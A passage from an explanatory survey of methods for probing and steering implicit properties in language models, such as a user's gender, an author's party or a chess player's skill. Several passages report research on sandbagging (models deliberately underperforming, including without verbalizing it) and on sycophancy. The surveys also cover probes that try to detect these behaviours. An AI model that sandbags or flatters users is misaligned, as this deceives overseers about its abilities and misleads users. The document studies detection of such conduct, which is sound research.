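| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

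The MLP matched the linear probe on the real task, but it could learn the random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Layer 2 was slightly less accurate than layer 1 but more selective, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from layer 1.

An author's party isn't a property of single words, so the random labels have to be assigned to a different unit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes the intermediate states of a model's reasoning, assigns one random label to all states at the same position in the chain and subtracts the control AUROC from the real one. For tweets, the natural unit would be the member of Congress, with one random party assigned to all of a member's tweets. If the probe could then predict the random party of new tweets by the same members, it would have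 to be recognizing the members. Laubrock shuffled the labels among texts from the same source, which lowered the average AUROC to 0.50 and so ruled out simple memorization.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memorizer, so a low control score may show only that the probe is bad at memorizing. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is small if a simple rule, learned from a few examples, predicts the labels well.

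### Separating what the model learned from what the probe learned

Unlike real labels, random labels follow no rule. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) instead used labels from an imaginary world whose rules differ from the real ones but are equally hard to learn. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text contained the first grid, the last grid and the program, but none of the grids in between. They then used probes to try to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock at each intermediate step.

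A probe could succeed at this in two ways. The model might keep track of the robot, or its activations might merely list the instructions so far, leaving the probe to work out where the robot is. To separate these, Jin and Rinard refitted the probe on the same activations but with labels from a world in which "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move, and "move" means turn right. From a bare list of instructions, the new rules are as easy to learn as the old ones. But the model was trained only on the old ones, so any knowledge of the robot that it has should help more with the old labels. The measure is

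accuracy with the real rules − accuracy with the altered rules

They prove that if the altered world is a fair comparison, a positive gap means some of the accuracy comes from what the model learned.

The gap was positive in all of the tests, and it sometimes ranked results differently from raw accuracy. The model's training programs had only certain lengths, so training covered the robot's state after some numbers of steps but not others. For the step counts covered in training, the largest probe had an accuracy of about 51% and a gap of about 15 points. For the others, accuracy was higher, at about 58%, but the gap was only about 7 points, apparently because more of the accuracy came from the probe itself.

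This method is hard to apply to an author's party. Swapping "Republican" and "Democrat" would be useless, because a linear probe can reverse the sign of its weights and do just as well, so the gap would always be zero. A researcher would instead have to know what people would write in a world where different language marked the two parties. Jin and Rinard acknowledge the problem and ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" is an adverb. For natural text, a more practical way to limit the probe's contribution is to test it on cues that never appeared in its training data.

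### From stated attributes to unstated cues

A probe can fail badly on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, the Gemma models' probes tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, with a median AUROC of about 0.37. The features that marked AI writing in the news articles were more typical of human writing in the chats.

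Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, had more success. They trained probes on messages in which users stated their gender, race and class, and tested them on messages in which users gave only hints, such as a name or a job. They used four open models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B.

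Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built a training set of 2,500 synthetic dialogues, spread evenly over the combinations of male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. Each dialogue also mentioned other people with different attributes, as in "I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe that only detected the words "rich" and "poor" would find both, so the probe had to learn which one applied to the user. They added 500 ordinary questions that revealed nothing about the user and translated a quarter of all prompts into ten other languages. They then fitted a logistic regression on the last token's activations at each layer and kept the layer with the best cross-validated score.

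On stated attributes, the AUROC exceeded 0.98 in the three larger models and 0.92 in OLMo. These scores are not very impressive, since a classifier that counted word pairs such as "I'm poor" might do as well, and the paper reports no such baseline. The results on hints are more interesting. In Magistral, the gender probe separated typical male from typical female first names with an AUROC of 0.989, and the race probe did about as well with last names (0.984).

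The researchers wrote 25 messages for each of 50 jobs and compared the gender probe's average reading for each job with the share of US workers in that job who are women. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both orders are identical, was 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral. The class probe's correlation with wages was lower, at 0.701 for GPT-OSS and about 0.4 for Magistral and Qwen. The probes also tended to agree with Americans' stereotypes in a survey about food, clothes, music and other items. GPT-OSS's probes put 80.3% of the pairs of items in the same order as the respondents for gender and race, and 68.3% for class.

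The training labels never linked nurses with women, so the probe's link between them must come from the model. This is the main strength of the design, and a word counter trained on the same dialogues would have no basis for making that link. In OLMo, whose training data are public, the gender readings for occupations also correlated with how often women appeared in those occupations in the data (r = 0.795).

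But the result doesn't quite show that the model represents the user as a woman. Even simple word vectors place some occupations closer to "woman" than others, and the probe might be detecting that association. A good test would be to write "my neighbor is a nurse" and see whether the probe's reading for the user stays the same. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did check that their probes could handle texts that stated a neighbor's or stranger's wealth or race, but they don't report this check for occupations.

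They also added the probes' directions to the activations at different strengths during generation. They asked the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user was called Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx, with 100 repetitions at each strength. The answers shifted steadily as the strength increased. This is evidence that the directions can influence what the models say about a user when asked, but weaker evidence that they influence ordinary replies. The researchers report no comparison with random directions.

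In an experiment without steering, which was closer to ordinary use, GPT-OSS received a user's first name as a stored memory and then recommended sports. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and powerlifting and martial arts more than twice as often for male-sounding ones. However, the name could have influenced the recommendations without acting through the direction that the probe found. Although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write that the representations actively shape such behaviour, they concede that their findings about the chain from training data to representations to outputs "demonstrate correlational patterns but do not establish causation". They add that the results may not carry over to real conversations.

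### When the text gives the answer away

A probe meant to detect a hidden property may depend on explicit statements of it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for three behaviours of language models: sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. The texts often contained direct evidence, such as a system prompt requesting the behaviour or written reasoning that mentioned it. Filtering out these passages reduced the AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on the unfiltered texts, and a near-chance 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

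A model can learn a user's gender or an author's party only from the text, so removing every cue would leave the probe with no evidence, and 0.5 would be the correct score. Sandbagging is different, because a model might intend to sandbag without any sign of it in the text. For gender or party, a researcher can remove explicit statements, such as "as a woman", and then perhaps strong hints, such as "my husband", leaving only style and choice of topic. Reporting the score at each stage would show how implicit a property the probe can detect. The dialogues of Chen and colleagues would be a good place to start, because the prompt used to generate them did not forbid users from stating their gender.

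### Which small edits move a probe

*What gives you away* studied such cues using 48 neutral messages that its author wrote to a chatbot. Editing one feature at a time produced 520 pairs. The probes followed those of Chen and colleagues and read five user attributes from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Emojis shifted the probe's gender score more than any other edit, including an outright statement of gender. The average shift was 0.62, compared with 0.035 for random edits. A single emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Moving the emoji to the middle of the message preserved 89% of the effect, so the effect was not only due to the emoji being close to the last token, where the probe reads.

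More complex grammar raised the predicted education level, while typos, missing punctuation and lowercase writing tended to lower it. Among price words, those like "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but those like "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. Expanding contractions or switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect on the predictions for any attribute.

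However, counting changed predictions can be misleading. For example, the gender probe already gave a neutral message a score of +2.75 (94% male). Adding "as a dad of three" raised the score to 5.5 (99.6% male), and "as a mum of three" lowered it to zero (50%). The two phrases had equal and opposite effects, but the second looks like a failure because the neutral score was well above zero. One commenter suggested that this male lean might come from the probe rather than the model. The post's author found some support for both explanations, since the model guessed "male" for 78% of neutral messages when asked, and the probe did so for 85%. Changes in the score are therefore safer to interpret than its absolute value.

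The probe also scored "My husband and I" as slightly more male than "My wife and I". It seems to have assigned the mentioned person's gender to the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried to prevent this kind of error by including other people in their training dialogues.

The pattern of effects was very similar when the author refitted the probes on three other models, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. Language models may share the same stereotypes about their users. But the refitted probes probably used the same synthetic dialogues, so the agreement could also come from those dialogues, perhaps because the women in them use more emojis. Counting the emojis would help decide between these explanations.

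The post includes one test of whether an edit also affects the reply. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the gender reading from 88% male to 90% female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but pushed the activations back along the gender direction, the extra reassurance disappeared. The push didn't restore the original state, because it moved the reading to 99.8% male, well past the starting point. The author also admits that this is a single example.

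## Checking that the output varies with the property and follows the probe reading

Before changing any activations, a researcher can run two checks. The first compares what the model writes after texts that differ in the property. The second tests whether the probe's score, read before the first output token, predicts what the model then writes. If the output doesn't vary with the property, the harder experiments are hardly worth running.

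### The total effect

To measure the total effect of a property, a researcher writes two versions of a text that differ in that property and compares the model's answers to them. If the answer is a single token, the researcher can compare its probabilities directly, because the model computes the whole distribution. For longer answers, the researcher has to sample many responses to each version and reduce each response to a number, such as the salary it recommends, or 1 if it offers reassurance and 0 if it doesn't.

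Suppose that 50% of the answers to one version offer reassurance, and 60% of the answers to the other. With n samples of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5·0.5/n + 0.6·0.4/n) = 0.7/√n

Ten samples of each version give a standard error of 0.22, more than twice the difference. To detect the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 385 samples of each version.

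Those samples would still describe only one pair of texts. If the effect varies between pairs with variance B, and the randomness of a single pair of answers adds variance W, then m pairs with k samples per version estimate the average effect with variance

B/m + W/(mk)

With B = W = 1 and a budget of 400 samples per version, the estimated average effect has a variance of 0.005 if 400 pairs are sampled once each, and 0.0225 if 50 pairs are sampled eight times each. Spending the budget on new texts therefore reduces the variance more than sampling the same texts repeatedly.

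Repeated samples matter more for the second check, which needs a good estimate of what the model tends to write after each text. If answers to the same text vary as much as average answers do between texts, a perfect predictor of a text's average answer has a correlation of only √(k/(k+1)) with the mean of k samples, which is 0.71 for one sample and 0.94 for eight. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) found a similar pattern when training networks to predict the average activations of a model's answers. Eight sampled answers per prompt gave most of the benefit of sixteen, and adding prompts helped more than adding answers.

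The decoding rule also affects whether a change in the model's probabilities changes its output. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. In a yes-or-no question, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.95 therefore has no effect on the answer, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

The prompt has to allow the output to vary with the property. When Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female (*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, 2025). A researcher who used that prompt would find almost no total effect of gender, whatever the model had inferred about the user.

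If the output distribution is the same for both versions of a text, no representation of the property can be affecting that output, unless effects along two routes through the model cancel out. An average difference of zero over many texts is weaker evidence. A model might recommend higher salaries to women than to men when they ask about nursing and lower ones when they ask about engineering, and the two differences could cancel out in the average.

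A clear total effect shows only that something in the text affects the output. Because real texts are not matched, the cause may well be something other than the property.

### Topic and group in real conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, by Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, studies this problem for chatbot users. It uses two collections of real conversations whose participants reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who mostly chose their own subjects. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations from 1,220 people in India and the United States, about three quarters of which began with one of 560 prewritten prompts.

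Neplenbroek and colleagues took 50 questions from each of five domains: salaries, government benefits, medicine, law and politics. They appended every question to every conversation and recorded the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. A typical salary question describes a job offer and the applicant's qualifications, and the model must answer with a single number in dollars. The other questions require a yes or no. For each conversation, they averaged the answers to the 50 questions in each domain to get one figure per domain.

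The differences between demographic groups were often statistically significant but always small. Where salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other domains, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. Individual conversations could differ much more, by up to $20,000 in salary and 50 percentage points in the other domains.

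That contrast is a little unfair to demographics, since averages always differ less than extreme individuals do. A better comparison takes pairs of PRISM users and asks how far apart their answers are, depending on whether they share a topic and a demographic group. For Gemma's salary recommendations, the average differences were:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
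| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Belonging to different groups adds $14 or $3 to the difference between two users' salaries, while discussing different topics adds $184 or $173. But users in the same group who discuss the same topic still get salaries that differ by $1,494 on average, so most of the variation comes from something else. This may be partly because the topics are broad. PRISM sorts 70% of its conversations into 22 clusters and puts the rest into a single leftover group.

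To compare topic with many other features at once, Neplenbroek and colleagues used regression. They described each conversation by its topic, the user's demographics, and measures of emotion, politeness, readability, vocabulary and length. The regression predicts the average answer ŷ as a weighted sum of these features, with weights βⱼ that minimize

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ₁Σ|βⱼ| + λ₂Σβⱼ²

This method is called ElasticNet. The first penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The second keeps the other weights small, which helps when features overlap, as topic and vocabulary do. Cross-validation determines the strengths λ₁ and λ₂, with all of a participant's conversations kept in the same fold.

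Topics generally had the largest weights. For Llama's salary recommendations on the Community Alignment Dataset, the regression explained 77.5% of the variance. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about job searches or tight budgets led to lower ones. A second type of regression, which allowed each participant a separate baseline, gave broadly similar results. Because the prewritten prompts were mostly assigned at random, the result for this dataset is better evidence of a causal effect than regressions usually provide. The user's opening topic does seem to change the advice, even when the later question is unrelated.

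In PRISM, people chose their topics, and the choices differed between groups. Younger users talked more about job searches, which was associated with lower salary recommendations, and they received slightly lower recommendations. Women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, which was associated with more liberal answers to political questions. Topics can therefore act as proxies, producing group differences even if the model never infers a user's age or gender.

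The study's numerical test of the proxy idea is less convincing. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the weights of the demographic features by 14.4% on average. If topic stood in for demographics, the reduction should be larger in PRISM, where users chose their topics. But the published reductions average about 7% in PRISM and a little over 20% in the Community Alignment Dataset. Indian and American participants in the latter may have received different prompts (one asks about cafes in Pondicherry), which would link topic to demographics in another way. The weights may also have fallen because the regression penalties shrink weak features once stronger ones are available.

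The study's probes reached a macro F1 of about 0.4 at best with all groups included, and about 0.7 when telling apart two groups of equal size, where guessing gives 0.5. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did little better when asked to state the users' demographics. It beat always naming the largest group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency, and it never predicted that a user was over 55.

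The weak probes and small group differences are consistent with each other, and they are good evidence that demographic inference isn't the main cause of varying advice in conversations like these. They don't show that a strong demographic representation would have no effect on the advice. The regressions used people's self-reported labels, not the probe's readings. If Gemma misidentified a few women as men and advised them accordingly, the regression would underestimate the influence of gender. A better test would add the readings to the regression and separately analyze the conversations where the probe is most confident. Neplenbroek's earlier work found strong inferences from stereotypical cues, which most of these conversations may lack.

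The outcome measure was also rather insensitive. Greedy decoding hides changes in probability that don't alter the most likely answer, and averaging over 50 questions hides effects in opposite directions. The salary questions already state the job and the applicant's experience, so the user's gender adds little information. Neplenbroek and colleagues probed only Llama and Gemma, and they did not intervene on any model's activations.

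### Predicting the output from the reading

In the second check, the researcher records the probe's score at the last token of each prompt, samples several answers, and tests whether prompts with higher scores lead to answers with more of the property.

Such readings can predict quite a lot about an answer before the model starts to write it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the prompt activations of eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict six features of the coming answer: its length, the number of reasoning steps, which of four animals would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after reasoning about a multiple-choice question, whether such an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly.

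The probes predicted all six properties better than chance. They still did so, though less well, when trained on one dataset and tested on another for the same task, such as two different sets of maths problems. Accuracy for the story's animal and for correctness was high at the start of the answer, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. The probes also predicted length far better than the models' own estimates did, which in most cases had little or no correlation with the actual length.

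Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their answer as soon as they have read the prompt. However, they used greedy decoding, so the prompt fully determined each answer. Anything a probe can predict from the activations could then, in principle, be predicted from the words of the prompt. For instance, hard maths problems tend to need more steps, so a probe that detects difficulty would predict the number of steps whether or not the model had planned them. The probes in this study were also small neural networks with one hidden layer, so the results don't directly concern linear directions.

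Readings along a single direction can predict behaviour too. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, computes a mean-difference direction for traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The researchers then used system prompts and example conversations to encourage or discourage each trait to varying degrees. The position of the last prompt token's activation along the trait's direction correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait, with r between 0.75 and 0.83. Most of this correlation came from differences between types of prompt. It was weaker among prompts of the same type, and the paper warns that the method may miss subtler changes.

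A common problem with the second check is that the probe may detect an instruction in the prompt rather than the property itself. If half of the prompts tell the model to flatter the user and half tell it not to, a direction that only detects the instruction will predict flattery very well. The researcher has to test whether the reading still predicts the output among texts that are otherwise alike.

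### What the text already predicts

One way to do this is to train a second predictor on the text alone. Let s be the probe's reading, t the text predictor's forecast and y the measured output. The partial correlation between s and y, which removes what t can explain linearly, is

(r_sy − r_st·r_ty) / √((1 − r_st²)(1 − r_ty²))

Suppose the reading correlates with the output at 0.5, the text forecast correlates with the output at 0.6, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.8. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.48, so the partial correlation is only 0.04. Despite its 0.5 correlation with the output, the reading adds almost nothing to the text forecast.

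The analysis should also control for the uncertainty of the output distribution, usually measured by its entropy, −Σ P(i) ln P(i). The entropy is 0.50 if the model gives "great" a probability of 0.8 and "terrible" 0.2, and 0.69 if both have 0.5. An unusual text can make a model less certain and so move both probabilities closer to 0.5. If the probe's score is also higher for unusual texts, it will predict fewer positive reviews even if it has nothing to do with sentiment. Adding the entropy to the regression, or comparing texts with similar entropy, shows whether this is happening.

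In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared probe predictions with the generated text unusually carefully. They gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. A language model then marked 23,355 events in the stories and recorded whether each one changed a character's inner state, a relationship between characters or the outside world. The researchers used linear probes at the end of each event to predict which kinds of change the next events would bring.

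The researchers scored the probes by average precision, on which random guessing scores the share of events that have the property. For the next event, the probes beat guessing by 0.19 to 0.28, depending on the model, and they could predict event types at least four events ahead. These results don't necessarily show that the model plans over a long stretch of the story, because a story about a quarrel will probably contain more changes in relationships later on, and any attentive reader could predict that.

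Jung and colleagues therefore ran the story so far through a separate text-embedding model and fitted the same kind of classifier to its output, once for the whole text and once for an average over its parts. The probes beat the better of these two classifiers by 0.041 to 0.090 when predicting the next event, but did not reliably beat both when predicting all later events. The probes' predictions of all later events may therefore reflect only what the story had already made likely.

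Even the advantage for the next event depends on the choice of text predictor. Activations are computed from the text, so apart from what the model learned in training, they can't add information about the property, only make it easier to extract. An embedding of just the recent text came closer to the probes for three of the four models, and a still stronger predictor might close the gap. The predictive advantage was also a poor guide to control. The probes scored highest on Gemma, but steering moved only OLMo in the intended directions.

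The text predictor should be given all the text that the model has processed when the probe is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes for a model's decision to intervene or abstain with a classifier based on word frequencies. The probes were only slightly better before the model reasoned but much better afterward, which the paper takes as evidence that information about the decision builds up during reasoning. But the classifier apparently received only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the written reasoning. A classifier given the reasoning too might have done just as well.

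### True labels and revealed beliefs

Researchers usually train a probe for a user's gender on the user's actual gender. If the model infers the wrong gender for some users, a probe that accurately read the model's inference would score badly on those users, even though its readings predicted the model's behaviour.

Choi and colleagues address this with the "revealed belief", their term for the attribute that the model's answers imply. They took conversations from PRISM and added a request for either a made-up Wikipedia summary of the user or an obituary. Llama 3.1 8B answered each request ten times, and GPT-4.1-mini judged which gender the answers implied. The researchers kept a conversation if the answers to both requests implied the same gender, correct or not. These two requests were the only ones they found that weren't strongly biased towards one answer, and they found none for Llama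 3.1 70B or for attributes other than gender.

The decoder used to read the activations is a second copy of Llama, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into its input. It was trained on synthetic prompts for which the revealed belief matched the intended attribute. On PRISM, the decoder's answer matched the user's true gender 61% of the time and the revealed belief 73% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the true gender 56% of the time. The decoder also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on true labels, even though only the probe was trained on PRISM conversations.

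This is a good reason for anyone studying what a model does to compare probe readings with its behaviour as well as with true labels. Training a probe on revealed beliefs, as Choi and colleagues did for comparison, can also help. Their comparison is less favourable to linear probes than it may seem, because the probes read only the last five tokens before the answer, while the decoder read the activations for the user's whole message.

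Like the linear probes discussed earlier, the decoder might be making the inference itself. It started as a copy of the model it reads, so it probably shares that model's stereotypes and would make the same mistakes. Its output would then match the revealed belief more often than the truth, even if the original model had no representation of gender at that point. Choi and colleagues also test interventions rather than relying on this agreement alone.

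### Why a strong correlation is not enough

Even a strong correlation can come entirely from a common cause, such as the topic of the text. Let the topic have a value t with variance 1, and let

reading = t + noise₁

output = t + noise₂

where the two kinds of noise are independent and each has variance 0.25. The correlation between reading and output is then 1/1.25 = 0.8, although neither affects the other. If a researcher changed the reading by hand, the output would stay the same. Controlling for topic would remove the correlation if the measure of topic were perfect. With something as coarse as 22 clusters, part of it would remain and could easily pass for an effect of the property.

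He and Jiralerspong used the activations of Qwen3.5 9B on a prompt to predict the average activations of its answers. A linear map explained 78% of the variance, and a neural network explained up to 88%. They then replaced the prompt activations with those of a different model, Qwen2.5 7B, on the same prompt. These predicted the answers of Qwen3.5 almost as well as its own activations did. They also worked nearly as well for Gemma 4 12B, a model from another company.

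Qwen2.5's activations can't have influenced what Gemma wrote, because the two models never interacted. They predict Gemma's answers because both models read the same prompt. A simple control for studies of implicit properties is therefore to fit the same kind of probe to a second model and test how well its readings predict the first model's output. If they do as well as the first model's own readings, the correlation is no evidence that the first model uses the representation. The first model might still use it, since two models can both infer a user's gender and act on the inference.

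Drawing more samples won't establish whether the representation or the text's wording shapes the output. A probe reading taken before the first output token is the same every time the model reads the same text, so it can't explain why sampled answers to that text differ. It can only explain differences between answers to different texts, and texts with different readings also differ in their words. Taking the reading later in the answer doesn't help, because the words already sampled then influence both the reading and whatever follows. To separate the effect of the representation from that of the text, a researcher has to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

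## Adding the property's direction during generation

The simplest way to change the activations while keeping the text the same is to add a vector to them as the model writes. Researchers call this steering. If w is the property's direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the strength of the push, the activation h becomes

h′ = h + a·w

and all later layers compute from h′ instead of h. A positive a pushes toward the property and a negative a pushes away from it. If the output changes as the property would predict, the direction is sufficient to change the output.

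### Layer, tokens and strength

Suppose h = (1, 2), w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 5. Adding aw to h gives h′ = (4, 6), and the probe's reading along w rises by 5, from 2.2 to 7.2. The probe's score at that layer will rise even if no later layer responds to the change, so evidence that steering worked has to come from the output, not from a higher probe score.

During generation, the program adds a·w at the chosen layer, lets the remaining layers finish, samples a token, appends it and repeats.

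The choice of layer strongly affects how well an intervention works. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, deleted a piece from a small model's representation of a chessboard and checked whether the model's next moves were legal without that piece. In an eight-layer model, the deletion worked 8% of the time at the first layer, 86% at the fifth and 43% at the last. Some researchers steer several layers at once, which requires a smaller addition at each layer because the residual stream carries every addition forward.

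Some researchers add the vector only to the tokens the model generates, and others also add it to the prompt. Adding it to the prompt changes the model's representation of the prompt, which affects the reply less directly than adding it to the generated tokens.

A strength of 5 is only meaningful relative to some scale. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. Another useful scale is the gap between the average readings of the two groups of texts. If Republican tweets have an average reading of 3 and Democratic tweets an average of 1, a push of 2 moves an average Democratic tweet to the Republican average, while a push of 10 moves it far beyond what is typical of either party.

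Searching over layers and strengths makes it easy to find a setting that works by luck. Raj guards against this by choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions, then testing that setting on new ones. The study covers four models and seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. The effects on behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the old and new questions. Side effects were harder to control. Among settings chosen to lower scores by at most one percentage point on three general ability tests, only 37.5% both changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

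### Scoring the output

The researcher generates many replies to the same prompts with the direction added, subtracted and left out, then counts how many replies in each group show the property rather than relying on a few striking examples. The person or model scoring the replies shouldn't be told which group each one came from.

Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but the format can affect the result. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering directions with five random vectors of the same length. The average standardized effect was 4.94 with the original coding of the answers and zero with the coding reversed. If a direction acted only on the answers' meaning, reversing the coding would make no difference. Researchers should therefore at least swap the answer letters, and preferably score free text too.

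### Controls for a push

Adding any large enough vector will change a model's output, so a researcher needs to show that the change involves the property. The first control is to vary the strength, a. The property should increase gradually with a before the text starts to lose coherence.

Reversing the sign is another. If E(a) is the change in the measured property at strength a, it splits into two parts:

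directional part = [E(a) − E(−a)] / 2

common part = [E(a) + E(−a)] / 2

Suppose a model writes 50% positive reviews without steering, 70% at +a and 60% at −a. The directional part is half the difference between the two steered rates, or 5 points. The common part is their average minus the unsteered rate, or 15 points, so most of the change at +a is a disturbance that makes reviews more positive regardless of sign. But a small push along almost any direction will have roughly opposite effects for opposite signs, so finding opposite effects doesn't show that the direction is the property's.

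That is the reason for comparing it with random directions. Most studies that do so give the random vectors the same length as the real one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, argue that this is too easy a test, because the model may hardly respond to a random vector of that length. They match the side effect instead, which they measure as the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions on unrelated prompts. For small pushes,

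KL ≈ ½·a²·(wᵀFw)

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. Suppose that the learned direction has a side effect of 0.1 and a random one of the same length has a side effect of 0.001. Since KL grows with the square of the strength, the random push has to be ten times as strong for a fair comparison.

Luo and colleagues applied this test to a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They compared it with 960 control directions of three kinds, all with a side effect of about 0.1. The learned direction shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23 logits.

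| Control directions | How they were built | 95th percentile of the shift | Controls with a larger shift than 4.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | Random numbers | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the main activation subspace | Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Randomized labels | Same text pairs, with the positive and negative texts swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

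The learned direction beat every control of the first two kinds, though one in twenty fully random directions produced more than half of its effect. It did not meet the strict threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance for the comparison with randomized labels. That failure is hard to interpret, because swapping labels at random often leaves much of the original direction intact. The four controls that did better than the learned direction had cosine similarities with it of 0.80 to 0.93.

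The average also doesn't show that, on at least seven of the 128 test items, adding the direction moved the answer the wrong way by 1.5 logits or more. The reversed direction passed its check, with an average shift of −3.90.

The last controls measure repetition, fluency, accuracy on unrelated tasks, and properties that adding the direction should not change. They are needed because a model that repeats "wonderful" forever will get a high score for positive sentiment. However, Raj found that settings that passed the three ability tests could still harm abilities that the tests didn't cover.

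### Three early demonstrations

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an LSTM that tracks sentiment in one unit, or number, of its hidden state. On film reviews, a sentiment classifier using that unit alone was almost as accurate (92.3%) as one using all 4,096 units (92.9%). Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, overwriting its value rather than adding to it.

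The reviews changed tone to match the unit's fixed value. This is good evidence that the unit affects the output, since the other 4,095 units were free to vary. But Radford and colleagues show samples without counting how many had the intended tone. Some samples with the unit fixed to negative still contain praise, such as "Great little item". The researchers suggest this reflects the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

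Karvonen's chess models are a much better measured example. They learned to predict the next character in 16 million records of online games, which gave the moves but not the players' ratings, so a player's skill is an implicit property of the text. A linear probe on the larger model distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the same architecture with random weights.

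Karvonen then added a skill vector to the activations and had the models play 5,000 games per condition against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program. The best-performing vector was the mean difference between high-skill and low-skill games, not the probe's weights. Win rates, with draws counted as half a win, were:

| Model and starting position | No push | Toward high skill | Toward low skill |
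|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The losses in this table are weaker evidence than the gains, because almost any disturbance could make a model play worse. Karvonen limited this problem by requiring over 98% of moves to remain legal. A general disturbance is much less likely to make a model play better. The larger model's gain of 2.7 points from the standard position is about three standard errors, though Karvonen reports the best settings found, which will have inflated it somewhat. The gain of 26.5 points after random moves is too large for this inflation to matter.

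Karvonen suggests that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicts weak play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. If so, adding the skill direction would bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't show in these games.

In the third example, Chen and colleagues built a chatbot dashboard that displays probes' readings of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change them. For steering, they trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's message and added these probes' directions at the 20th through 29th layers, with a strength of 8 at each.

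Chen and colleagues tested the effect by writing, for each attribute, 30 questions that might have different answers depending on that attribute. They generated two answers to each question, for instance one steered toward a female user and one toward a male user, and asked GPT-4 to identify which was which. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, where guessing would give 50%. With the original probes' directions, it was right for 80% to 93%.

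These counts compare two opposite pushes, so they don't show how far either answer departs from one generated without a push. The test also didn't measure whether the answers were still accurate. In one example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a push toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### Steering toward a party

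Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding the direction of her party probe (AUROC 0.945) to the activations at layer 18. The added vector was 15% to 30% of the length of the activation. Most of her 150 prompts were beginnings of sentences on disputed topics, such as "Medicare for All would", which the model could complete from either party's point of view.

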